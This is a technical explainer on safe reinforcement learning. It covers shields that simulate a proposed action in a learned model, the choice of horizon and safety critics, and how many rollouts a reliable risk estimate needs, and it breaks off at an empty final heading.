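# Estimating the Risk of a Learner's Actions by Simulation in a Learned Model

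## The learner, its model and the check before it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by acting and observing the results. Researchers have used it to play complex games, steer robot arms and control industrial processes. Learning this way involves mistakes, and some can't be undone. A robot that falls off a ledge, for example, may not get a second attempt. One remedy is to try an action in simulation first. The program builds a model of its surroundings from its own experience and uses it to simulate the action and what follows many times. It then takes the action only if a small enough share of the simulations turn out badly. Researchers often call such a risk check a shield.

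### States, actions and unknown probabilities

The learner, or agent, is the program that learns. At each time step, it observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, its position and speed) and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly by chance, and the learner receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the learner takes action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field.

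A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes with an element of chance. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the weighted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A learner that knew the transition probabilities and the rewards could work out the best policy without taking any actions. Normally it does not know them, so it has to try things out. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a recent framework for safe learning, describes the transition probabilities as "generally unknown" in its definition of them. The learner in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method. It usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but with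 a small fixed probability it takes a random one, because an action it would otherwise never try might be better.

### Why trial and error is dangerous

Random actions do no harm in a video game that restarts, but they can in a chemical plant, the example Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) use in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The plant may explode above some temperature or pressure, and a learner that earns reward for the plant's yield could discover that limit by crossing it. Brorholt and colleagues make the general point that a learner that explores will necessarily take unsafe actions, some of them potentially devastating. Switching on the protection only after the learner has explored and learned a full model does not help much, because the harm happens during the exploring.

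Geibel and Wysotzki had two objections to using a large negative reward to discourage the explosion. The best policy under such a penalty will generally avoid the explosion, but the remaining probability of an explosion is unknown, so it cannot be held under a chosen level. They also thought it inappropriate to put human lives and the plant's yield on one scale. Penalising variability in the return is not a solution either. In a small grid world, they found that a policy heading for the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible.

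A more developed approach, the constrained Markov decision process, gives unsafe events a cost of their own and caps the expected total. Geibel and Wysotzki proved that if entering an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected total cost (without discounting) equals the probability of the unsafe event. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli correctly object that such a cap holds only in expectation and does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur, but neither does a rule that tolerates a small risk. The more important difference is timing. A constraint in the training objective shapes the policy gradually, while a check on each action can intervene as soon as there is a usable model.

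Such a check has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down long before the edge, because it can still be on the road when it is already too close to stop. The number of steps that a risk estimate covers is its horizon, H.

### Models learned from experience

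The learner does not know the transition probabilities it needs to look ahead, so it estimates them from what it has seen. These estimates form the learned model, of which there are four main kinds.

The simplest model is a table of counts. The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is the number of times this happened divided by the number of times the learner took a in s. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule to analyse small worlds with finitely many states. A table is transparent, but it cannot cover every possible camera image.

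A Gaussian process is a statistical method for quantities that vary smoothly, such as position and speed. It predicts the next state as a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger where the learner has little data nearby. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use these bell curves to calculate the spread of future states without drawing samples. However, Gaussian processes scale poorly to large amounts of data.

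Ensembles of neural networks scale better. Several networks learn from the same record of experience, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) built a safety check on such an ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. Ensembles are also useful because they separate two kinds of uncertainty. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* that the variance each network predicts represents randomness in the world, which more data cannot remove, while disagreement between the networks points to a lack of data.

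Latent world models are used for learners that see only images. A neural network compresses each image, together with a memory of earlier ones, into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and learns to predict how that list will change. The learner can then simulate its actions using these lists, without producing images. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) adds an output that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. The network has to learn this labelling too, so it may predict a robot's movement correctly and still label an unsafe position as safe.

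### Three risks beside a ledge

Suppose a robot has to cross a workshop. The fast route takes 10 steps beside a ledge. A slower route stays well away from the ledge and is safe. On each step of the fast route, the robot slips and falls with probability 0.004, regardless of what happened on earlier steps. The robot does not know this probability.

The true risk, p, is the real probability that an unsafe state comes up within the horizon if the learner takes the proposed action, given how it will behave afterwards. Here the proposed action is to set out along the ledge, the behaviour afterwards is to keep walking, and H is 10. The robot gets through only if all ten steps go well, so

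p = 1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%.

The horizon is part of this definition. Over five steps the same formula gives 2.0%, although the ledge is exactly as slippery as before.

Now suppose the robot has practised beside the ledge on a safety line and slipped 3 times in 1,000 steps, when the average would have been 4. A table of these counts gives an estimated chance of a slip of 0.003 per step. The risk of the route in the learned model, called the model risk p_M, is therefore 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3.0%.

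In a world this small, the robot could calculate the model risk exactly. In a large model the calculation takes too long, so the learner estimates the risk by sampling. It simulates the route in the model repeatedly, drawing the outcome of each step at random from the learned probabilities. Each simulation is called a rollout. If the robot falls in 2 of 100 rollouts, its risk estimate is 2%.

The walk along the ledge therefore has a true risk of 3.9%, a model risk of 3.0% and a risk estimate of 2%, and the robot sees only the estimate. Both gaps happen to be about one percentage point here, but they have different causes. The gap between the risk estimate and the model risk is sampling error from using only 100 rollouts, and more rollouts will shrink it. The gap between the model risk and the true risk is model error, which only more or better experience of the ledge can reduce. Even a million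 rollouts would only bring the estimate very close to 3.0%, which is still wrong. In their 2023 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli also treat the two problems separately, with one theorem for rollouts from the true transition probabilities and a second, under an extra assumption about the model's accuracy, for rollouts from a learned approximation.

### From known models to learned ones

In 2001, Peter Geibel defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, and Geibel and Wysotzki built on that definition in a joint paper first published in 2005. They marked certain states as errors, ended the run there, and defined the risk of a state under a given policy as the probability that a run from that state ends in an error. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the idea and specified that ending in an error means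 damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or something outside it. The 2005 method sought the highest return among policies whose risk stayed below a threshold chosen by the user. It learned from episodes without a model and did not check single actions. A check on single actions came from formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems obey their specifications. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in advance from a safety rule, written in a logical language, and a coarse, conservative model of the surroundings. The shield either gave the learner a list of safe actions or corrected the learner's choice, and it interfered only where safety required it. Its guarantee held however slowly the learner learned, but someone had to supply the model.

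When outcomes are partly random, complete safety is often out of reach, and a shield that requires it can leave the learner with no permitted actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore accepted a small probability of violation and blocked an action only when its risk was too high compared with that of the safest action available. They built part of their model from data by counting how the other moving agents in a scene behaved. A method by He and colleagues replaced the handmade model with a learned latent world model, sampled futures in it, and overrode the action when too many of them were unsafe, but it gave up the formal guarantee. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli restored part of that guarantee with statistical bounds, and needed only an expert to label states as safe or unsafe. Recent versions differ mainly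 in how much they assume. Brorholt and colleagues learn the transition probabilities while the learner trains, but assume that it knows from the start which transitions are possible. *RECREG*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, has one mode for known probabilities, one for probabilities estimated from counts, and one that estimates the risk without a model. The less the designer supplies, the more any guarantee depends on the quality of what the learner has learned, which is usually poor early in training.

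### The risk check as a loop

The check needs two policies. The task policy is the behaviour the learner is training to earn reward. The backup policy is cautious and takes over when the check rejects an action. Beside the ledge, it sends the robot round by the slow route. An engineer can sometimes provide the backup policy ready-made, for example as a simple controller that returns a machine to a stable position. Otherwise the learner has to train this policy too, to avoid unsafe states without regard for reward. The loop outlined below is close to the algorithm in the 2023 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli.

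1. The learner observes the current state, and the task policy proposes an action.
2. Starting with that action, the learner runs m rollouts in the learned model, each up to H steps long.
3. It counts the rollouts that reach an unsafe state and divides by m. This share is the risk estimate.
4. It compares the estimate with the risk tolerance Δ, the highest risk at which it may still act, less a margin ε for error in the estimate. If the estimate is no higher than Δ − ε, the learner takes the proposed action. If it is higher, the backup policy chooses instead.
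5. The learner records what actually happened, uses the record to improve the model and the policies, and returns to the first step. The record grows only where the learner goes: a robot that the check always sends round by the slow route collects no new data about the ledge.

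## Simulating what would follow a proposed action

The result of simulating and counting depends on what the designer treats as unsafe, what the learner does in the simulation after its first action, and where the simulation stops. Goodall and Belardinelli had to make these choices for their 2023 algorithm, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). They built it on DreamerV3, a learning system with a latent world model, and tried it on Atari 2600 games.

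### One check from start to finish

Suppose the task policy has just proposed an action. AMBS then goes through the following steps.

1. Take the current latent state as the start of a new rollout.
2. Apply the proposed action in the learned model and draw the next latent state at random from the probabilities the model predicts.
3. Let the task policy choose an action in this simulated state, draw the state that follows, and continue in the same way until the rollout is H steps long.
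4. Predict a cost for each simulated state, close to 0 if it looks safe and close to a fixed number C if it looks unsafe.
5. Add up the costs along the rollout, giving later ones slightly less weight, and mark the rollout unsafe if the total reaches a set limit.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are m rollouts (512 in the Atari experiments), and use the share of unsafe ones to choose between the proposed action and the backup policy.

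All the rollouts begin with the same state and action. They diverge because the model draws each next state at random, and because the task policy may also choose its actions partly at random. The risk estimate therefore averages over chance in both the world and the learner's behaviour. The robot's two simulated falls from the ledge count equally, even if one came at step 4 and the other at step 9, and what happens after a fall does not affect the estimate.

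Goodall and Belardinelli set the limit in step 5 to the smallest amount that one unsafe state can add to the total. An unsafe state at step t adds γᵗ⁻¹C, where γ is the discount factor, so the smallest amount is γᴴ⁻¹C, at the last step. If the cost predictions are exact, a rollout whose total stays below the limit contains no unsafe state. With their settings (C = 10, γ = 0.997 and 15 simulated steps), the limit is about 9.6.

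Labelling each state safe or unsafe would avoid this arithmetic, but Goodall and Belardinelli prefer costs because they let the model spread its uncertainty over neighbouring states. If the model is uncertain whether a crash will come at step 6 or step 7, it can predict half the cost at each, and the total still reaches the limit. Fifteen states with a predicted cost of 0.7 each are also enough to reach the limit, though none of them is alarming alone.

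AMBS grew out of latent shielding, He and colleagues' method, which does use safe-or-unsafe labels. Rollouts in latent shielding also follow the task policy, since simulating actions the learner is unlikely to take would waste computing time. He and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the simulated actions so that the rollouts cover nearby behaviour too. They did not train a backup policy. When their shield rejects an action, it tries the others until one leads to a safe rollout, and picks at random if none does.

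He and colleagues also left the shield off at the start of training, because a network that initially labels every state unsafe would stop the learner from exploring and so from collecting the experience needed to correct the labels. In their grid world, they first switched the shield on for every third episode, then for every second one, and finally for all of them. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), a forerunner of AMBS, dropped this schedule and introduced the predicted costs and a backup policy that learns to keep those costs low.

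### What counts as unsafe

For the Atari games, the labels that AMBS needs came from *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, in which Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties by hand. Some depend on the game's own counters, so that losing a life is unsafe. Others depend on the picture. In *Assault*, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and a program can detect this from the coloured heat bar on the screen. Giacobbe and colleagues admit that their choice of properties is highly subjective. A risk estimate therefore depends on the judgement behind the labels and omits any harm that nobody labelled.

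Labels on single states can express rules such as "no collisions, and stop at a red light", but not rules about the order or timing of events. In the game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli test a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A picture of a submarine with a diver on board does not show how long the diver has been there.

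RECREG tracks such rules with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and switches between them as events occur. The automaton for the diver rule has 31 states and works like a countdown. When the rule has been irreversibly broken, the automaton enters a state that marks the violation. The learner treats the state of the game and the state of the automaton as one combined state. Breaking the rule then means reaching an unsafe combined state, so the learner can count rollouts as before. However, it has more states to learn about, with up to 31 combined states for every state of the game.

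This works only for rules whose violation shows after a finite number of steps. It works for "surface within 30 steps" but not for "surface at some point", because the submarine could always surface later. In the version of RECREG that learns from images, Goodall and Belardinelli leave out the explicit pairing and rely on the world model's memory to learn when the rule is broken. This is convenient, but the model must then retain the relevant events as well as predict movements correctly.

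When nobody can say in advance which states are unsafe, Pflueger and Everett (2025) suggest in *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control* that we check whether the learner can undo the action. A later version of the work, *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), explains that a new state is safe if the learner can return from it to one already known to be safe. The learner can then use the new state to show that others are safe. Their planner simulates many sequences of actions in a simulator of the actual dynamics instead of a learned model, and it looks for one that leads back instead of counting how many go wrong.

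*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) turns the same idea into a graded estimate. A neural network predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the learner is to get back to its starting conditions under a recovery policy, with slower recoveries counting for less. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the action with the best prospects of recovery replaces the proposed one.

Reversibility is an imperfect measure of safety. If the ledge were too narrow to turn round on, the robot could not undo its first step, even though it would reach the other side 96 times out of 100. A collision with a person can also look reversible if the state records only the robot's position, because the robot can drive back to where it started. Reversibility is most useful where the main danger is getting stuck or breaking down, and less useful where the harm falls on something the state does not record.

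### What the learner does next

True risk, as defined in the ledge example, depends on how the learner will behave after the action. Every rollout therefore has to assume some later behaviour, and that assumption can change the estimated risk by a factor of ten.

In a variant of the example, the robot can step back onto the slow route without risk after its first step along the ledge. The proposed action is still that first step.

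AMBS assumes the learner will keep following its task policy. This policy earns its reward by crossing quickly, so in the rollouts the robot ignores the new option and walks all ten steps. The model risk is still 3.0%.

RECREG assumes that the learner takes the proposed action and then switches to the backup policy. In the rollouts, the robot takes one step along the ledge and then steps back, so it has only one chance to slip and the model risk is 0.3%. This is the probability that the robot comes to harm even if it leaves the ledge immediately after the proposed action.

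*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines risk as the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the learner always takes the action it currently expects to be safest. It calculates this risk by multiplying transition probabilities step by step, without rollouts. On the ledge, the safest next action is to step back, so the estimated risk is again 0.3%.

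RECREG's backup policy produces the same figure only if it is well trained. A partly trained policy might take two more steps along the ledge before stepping back, which would give the robot three chances to slip.

| What the robot does after the first step | Steps on which it can slip | Model risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking (task policy) | 10 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Takes two more steps, then steps back (half-trained backup policy) | 3 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
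| Steps back at once (trained backup policy) | 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Takes the safest known action, which is to step back | 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Suppose the tolerance is 1%, with no margin. With the task policy in the rollouts, the check rejects the first step and the robot takes the slow route. With the trained backup policy, the check allows the first step, because the robot could still step back. If the robot can step back from every point on the ledge, the check allows every later step for the same reason. The robot then walks the whole ledge at a true risk of 3.9%, although each check estimated a risk of 0.3%.

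RECREG deals with this by giving each step a small tolerance, with the tolerances adding up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk then stays within that limit, however unsafe the task policy is. The proof requires that the check classifies each action correctly and that the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. The backup policy need not be the best possible, but a better one lets the learner take more actions.

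In practice, the learner follows its task policy and later checks interrupt it, which neither assumption captures. AMBS leaves those checks out of its rollouts, so it overstates the risk wherever a check would stop the learner in time. Its estimate also changes whenever the task policy does. The same first step along the ledge may look risky while the policy is still clumsy and acceptable a week later, once the policy has improved.

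An earlier method, Recovery RL, trains a network to predict the risk of the learner as it actually acts, with the overrides included. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can make the check too cautious, even though it seems the most realistic choice. An action may be recoverable and still look dangerous because of what the task policy would do afterwards, so the check blocks it unnecessarily. Their argument is convincing when the learner has a reliable backup policy, but switching to the backup policy in the rollouts is itself risky while that policy is still poor.

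Assuming that the learner will take the safest known actions has a different weakness. The learner picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, and the lowest of several uncertain estimates is often too low. If the robot has stepped back only twice, both times safely, a table of counts will put the risk of stepping back at zero. The estimated risk of the first step along the ledge then depends on an escape that the robot has hardly tested.

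### How far ahead to simulate

Simulating only a few steps ahead can reveal a danger too late to avoid it. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot in a small grid world that contains two vats of acid. The robot looks two squares ahead, which is enough to see and avoid one vat. The other vat lies at the end of a conveyor belt that the robot can't leave once it is on. Two steps of simulation show only the belt, which looks harmless.

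Giacobbe and colleagues faced the same problem in Atari games. Their method, bounded-prescience shielding, uses the game's emulator rather than a learned model. It runs the emulator forward from the current state and allows an action if at least one sequence of later actions keeps the game safe up to the horizon. In effect, it assumes that the player will act as safely as possible afterwards. If no safe sequence exists, the shield keeps the player's original choice.

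The main experiments used a horizon of 5 steps. An Atari game can offer 18 actions at each step, so there may be 18⁵, or almost 1.9 million, sequences to search, and each extra step can multiply the work by 18. The search is usually much quicker, because the shield first follows the actions that the player prefers and looks for alternatives only when those lead to an unsafe state.

Simulating five steps ahead was enough for what Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow properties, where the program can still avoid a violation at some point in the last ten frames before it. With the shield, two trained game-playing programs satisfied all of these properties. Five steps do not help in *Bowling*, where missing all the pins counts as unsafe, because the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier.

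A learned latent model takes less computation to run than an emulator, so it allows longer rollouts. In He and colleagues' work on latent shielding, the shield looked only 2 steps ahead in a grid world and 6 steps ahead in a game where a car has to stop at the edge of a cliff. Goodall and Belardinelli give the horizon of latent shielding as 15 steps, but that is the length of the simulated futures He and colleagues used to train the learner's policy.

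Accuracy is the main limit on how far ahead a learned model can simulate. The model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so small errors can build up along the rollout. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli simulate only 15 steps in AMBS. They wanted to look 30 steps ahead, so they use a safety critic to cover the remaining 15.

A safety critic is a neural network that predicts the total future cost from a given state if the learner follows its task policy. It learns these predictions backward, one state at a time. On the conveyor belt, it first learns that the last square before the acid has a high cost, then that the square before it does, and so on back to the start of the belt. After that, even a two-step rollout that ends on the belt gets a high cost estimate, because the critic adds the cost expected after the rollout ends.

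In AMBS, the total cost of a rollout is the predicted cost of the first 14 simulated states plus the critic's prediction at the 15th. The limit drops to γ²⁹C, or about 9.2, which is the cost an unsafe state at step 30 would add. AMBS treats the first unsafe state as the end of the episode, so the critic should never predict more than C. If episodes continued after a violation, two violations after step 30 could together exceed the limit, and the check would reject an action for events beyond its horizon.

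The critic detects near-certain dangers much better than moderate ones, because it predicts an average cost and the limit is close to the full cost of a violation. If the simulated states themselves look safe, the critic's prediction reaches the limit only when a violation is more than 90% likely. This is true of the conveyor belt, because anyone who steps on it is certain to end up in the acid. But suppose the robot simulated only five steps along the ledge and left the other five to a critic. The risk in those last five steps is 1.5% in the model, so the critic would predict a cost of about 0.15, and hardly any rollout would change from safe to unsafe. The risk estimate would be about 1.5% instead of 3.0%. For moderate dangers, then, simulating 15 steps and adding a critic is not equivalent to simulating 30 steps.

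AMBS also trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli chose this because such networks tend to overestimate, and exaggerating the danger would make the learner too cautious. However, AMBS also uses the lower prediction when the critics disagree about a real danger. The critics avoid a long chain of predictions, but they can still learn the model's mistakes because they are trained on futures simulated in the same model.

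### When danger does not show in time

With or without a critic, the check covers a limited number of steps, so its usefulness depends on danger appearing within those steps. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, state this assumption precisely for worlds without chance. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. They then assume that the unsafe state always follows within some number of steps, H*. For example, a car too close to a pedestrian to stop is in an irrecoverable state, and it will hit the pedestrian within the time it would need to brake to a halt. A learner with a perfect model that looks H* steps ahead can recognise such states before it enters them.

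RECREG needs a similar assumption for worlds with chance. If the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state is at or above the tolerance for a step, the risk of reaching one within H* steps must be as well. On an endless ledge, the robot would certainly fall eventually, but its true risk of falling within 27 steps is already above 10%. In a world with finitely many states, a fixed policy and a fixed tolerance, a sufficient horizon almost always exists, because the risk over H steps climbs towards the eventual risk as H grows. However, that horizon may be far too long to simulate.

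Goodall and Belardinelli recommend increasing the horizon until the learner is as safe as required, or choosing it from knowledge of the task. For a rule with an automaton, the number of steps from its starting state to the violation is often a good guide. They add that a horizon longer than necessary only adds computing time, which is true when the transition probabilities are known. When the learner has to estimate them, their theorem requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon quadruples the experience needed.

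The diver rule in *Seaquest* shows how a check can fail when its horizon is too short. Suppose the submarine picks up a diver when it is 40 steps below the surface. It can't surface within 30 steps, so it is already certain to break the rule. But a rollout of 15 steps contains no violation, so without a good critic the check would allow the pickup. *Bowling* would be harder still, because the ball may miss several hundred frames after the throw. AMBS repeats each action for four frames, so its 30 steps cover only 120 frames.

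In a world with continuous quantities, there may be no sufficient horizon. If a robot's brakes leak fluid and it cannot repair the leak, the brakes will eventually fail, but a smaller leak takes longer to cause the failure. Since a leak can be arbitrarily small, for any horizon some leaks are too slow to cause a failure within it. The practical remedy is to label the leak itself as unsafe. This requires knowing that a leak leads to brake failure, which is the kind of knowledge about the dynamics that Thomas and colleagues wanted to spare the engineer.

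## How many simulations an estimate needs

Suppose the learned model is exactly right, so that sampling error is the only error. The robot's model gives a slip probability of 0.004 per step, and the model risk of the ledge route equals the true risk of 3.9%. A batch of 100 rollouts can still produce an estimate of 1% or 7%. The likely size of the error depends on the number of rollouts and on the risk itself.

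### The standard error

Give each rollout a score of 1 if it reaches an unsafe state and 0 if it does not. The risk estimate is the average score. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the variance of an average of m independent scores is m times smaller. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the risk:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m).

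On the ledge, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 100 rollouts, 0.86 with the 512 rollouts that AMBS uses, and 0.19 with 10,000. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of m, the number of rollouts, so each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many rollouts.

An error of 1.9 points can change decisions. A batch of 100 rollouts has a 24% chance of containing two falls or fewer. If the robot walks the ledge only when the estimate is 2% or less, it will do so about one time in four, at almost twice the acceptable risk.

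The formula also contains p, which the learner does not know, so the usual practice is to substitute the estimate. This fails badly when the batch contains no falls, because the estimate and the standard error are then both zero, even though 100 rollouts without a fall don't prove the ledge harmless.

### A bound for any risk

Hoeffding's inequality does not need p. For m independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this expression equal to the failure probability δ and solving for m gives

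m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This is the first theorem in Goodall and Belardinelli's AMBS paper. An estimate within one percentage point of the true value at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) takes 18,445 rollouts.

Using the standard error gives a much smaller number. With many rollouts, the estimate closely follows a bell curve and lies within 1.96 standard errors of the risk 95% of the time. By this approximation, the ledge's risk requires 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε², or about 1,450 rollouts.

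Most of the gap comes from the variance. Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every possible risk, including 50%, where the variance p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25. The variance on the ledge is 0.038, 6.6 times smaller. Even at a risk of 50%, the approximation would require only 9,604 rollouts, so the bound requires nearly twice as many as needed in the worst case.

The AMBS experiments use 512 rollouts and an ε of 9 points, for which the bound gives a δ of 0.05%. At the usual 95% confidence, the same 512 rollouts guarantee an error of no more than 6 points. The actual error at a risk of 3.9% would usually stay below 1.7 points, but the bound does not get tighter when the risk is low. However, a designer can calculate m before running any simulations, and the bound applies to any score between 0 and 1, not just a count of falls.

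### Exact intervals

After the rollouts are run, an exact binomial interval, the best known being the Clopper–Pearson interval, is usually a better choice than the Hoeffding interval. Its upper end is the risk at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is δ/2, and its lower end is the risk at which the probability of a count at or above the observed one is δ/2. It is never wider than the Hoeffding interval because it uses the exact binomial probabilities, which Hoeffding's inequality only bounds, and it is much narrower for small risks.

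| Method (95% confidence) | 2 unsafe rollouts out of 100 | 20 unsafe rollouts out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 4.7% | 2.2% to 5.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% | 2.4% to 6.0% |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 15.6% | 0 to 9.9% |

The normal approximation gives the narrowest intervals in the table, but with 100 rollouts on the ledge, its 95% intervals contain the true risk only about 90% of the time. Nearly all the misses underestimate the risk. In 9% of batches the robot falls at most once, and the whole interval then lies below the true value of 3.9%.

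*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness throughout statistical model checking, which estimates the probabilities of events in a formal model from random simulations. Many of the field's tools used the normal approximation and were wrong more often than their stated error rates allowed. Others used Hoeffding's bound and ran far more simulations than necessary. The paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval.

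The exact interval is less convenient for planning, because its width depends on the count. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that the interval is widest when half of the samples are positive. A designer who plans for that case needs about 9,700 rollouts for an error of one percentage point. Budde and colleagues describe a two-step procedure that needs fewer rollouts and uses part of δ for a rough first estimate. On the ledge, a pilot batch of 500 rollouts with 20 falls would rule out risks above 7% at 99% confidence. With the remaining 4% failure probability, about 3,000 more rollouts are then enough for the same error.

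### When no rollout turns unsafe

A check often sees no violations at all. If the risk is p, the probability of m clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ. When this number is below 5%, a clean batch supports the claim that the risk is lower than p at 95% confidence. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p for δ = 0.05.

It takes 299 rollouts without a failure to support the claim that the risk is below 1%, and about 30,000 to support the claim that it is below 0.01%. These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson interval with a count of zero and all of δ on the upper side. Hoeffding's bound, also one-sided, would need about 15,000 rollouts for the first claim and 150 million for the second, because the number of rollouts it needs to show that the risk is below p grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p.

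The rule also helps interpret experiments that report perfect safety. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, tested a shield on three simulated control tasks, using 50 scenarios with 3 random seeds, and reported a safety probability of 1.0. If that makes 150 independent runs per task, the result supports only a failure probability below 2% for each task.

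The rule prevents the learner from taking many acceptable actions. An action with a true risk of 0.5% passes the 299-rollout test only 22% of the time. A designer can allow one unsafe rollout, but then needs 473 rollouts to support the same claim and must choose that number in advance.

### Simulating rare dangers more often

An error of one percentage point is too large for estimating a risk of 0.01%. For rare events, the relative standard error matters more, and it is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of unsafe rollouts. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 unsafe rollouts, regardless of the number of safe ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives figures for a Go2, a four-legged robot, with a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, observing one failure requires about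 2,800 rollouts on average, and observing 100 requires about 280,000.

Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts needed by simulating a more dangerous world and correcting for the change. Suppose the ledge is much less slippery, with a slip probability of 1 in 100,000 per step and a ten-step risk of 0.01%. Plain simulation would need about a million rollouts for a relative standard error of 10%. The robot instead simulates the walk with a slip probability of 1 in 10, so about 65% of its rollouts end in a fall. Each fall's weight is the probability of that rollout in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. A fall on the first step has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. A fall on the tenth step has a weight of 0.00026, because the altered model also made the nine safe steps before it less likely. The risk estimate is the sum of the weights divided by m. It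 is correct on average, and about 70 rollouts give the same relative standard error of 10%.

The method works only if the altered model exaggerates the dangers that account for most of the risk. Suppose a gust of wind can also blow the robot off the ledge at the start, with a probability of 0.01%, so that the total risk is 0.02%. The altered model exaggerates slips but leaves gusts as rare as before, so more than 99% of batches of 70 rollouts will contain no gust. In those batches, the estimate is near half the true risk, and the similar weights make it look precise. If a batch does contain a gust, that rollout has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to more than 1.4%, about 70 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this failure under-coverage.

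The Go2 evaluation mixes in a small share of sampling that keeps every scenario possible, which prevents the method from missing a danger completely. The weights can still become very uneven because they multiply from step to step. A factor of 1.5 per step grows to 58 over ten steps. Large weights also rule out direct use of Hoeffding's bound, which requires scores in a known, reasonably narrow range. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with its own finite-sample guarantee.

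Finding a failure is easier than estimating its probability. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two learned sampling methods that found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random testing found none. Finding failures helps an engineer who can fix them, but a risk check also needs correct weights on the samples, because it has to compare a probability with a tolerance.

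Multilevel splitting leaves the model unchanged and runs more simulations from rollouts that are getting closer to danger. For a robot that drifts gradually towards the edge instead of slipping without warning, the designer might mark four levels, the last of them the fall itself. The learner simulates until some rollouts reach the first level, copies those, continues the copies with fresh random draws, and repeats this at every level. It then estimates the risk by multiplying together the share of rollouts that reached the next level at each stage. If each share is about 10%, the product is 0.01%. With 1,000 simulations per level, the relative standard error is about 19% in the ideal case. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 rollouts to achieve the same error.

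Splitting works only if rollouts pass through increasingly dangerous states before they fail. It is useless on the original ledge, where the robot is safe on one step and falls on the next, so there is no intermediate state to copy. It also works poorly if the levels measure the wrong thing, such as distance to the edge when the real threat is an overheating motor. A few early rollouts may then supply all the later copies, which share a history and can all miss the same route to failure. A related method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of several importance distributions over a few rounds to cover more than one kind of failure. It accurately estimated probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples, but these don't show that it would be accurate when there is a failure that none of the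 distributions reaches.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

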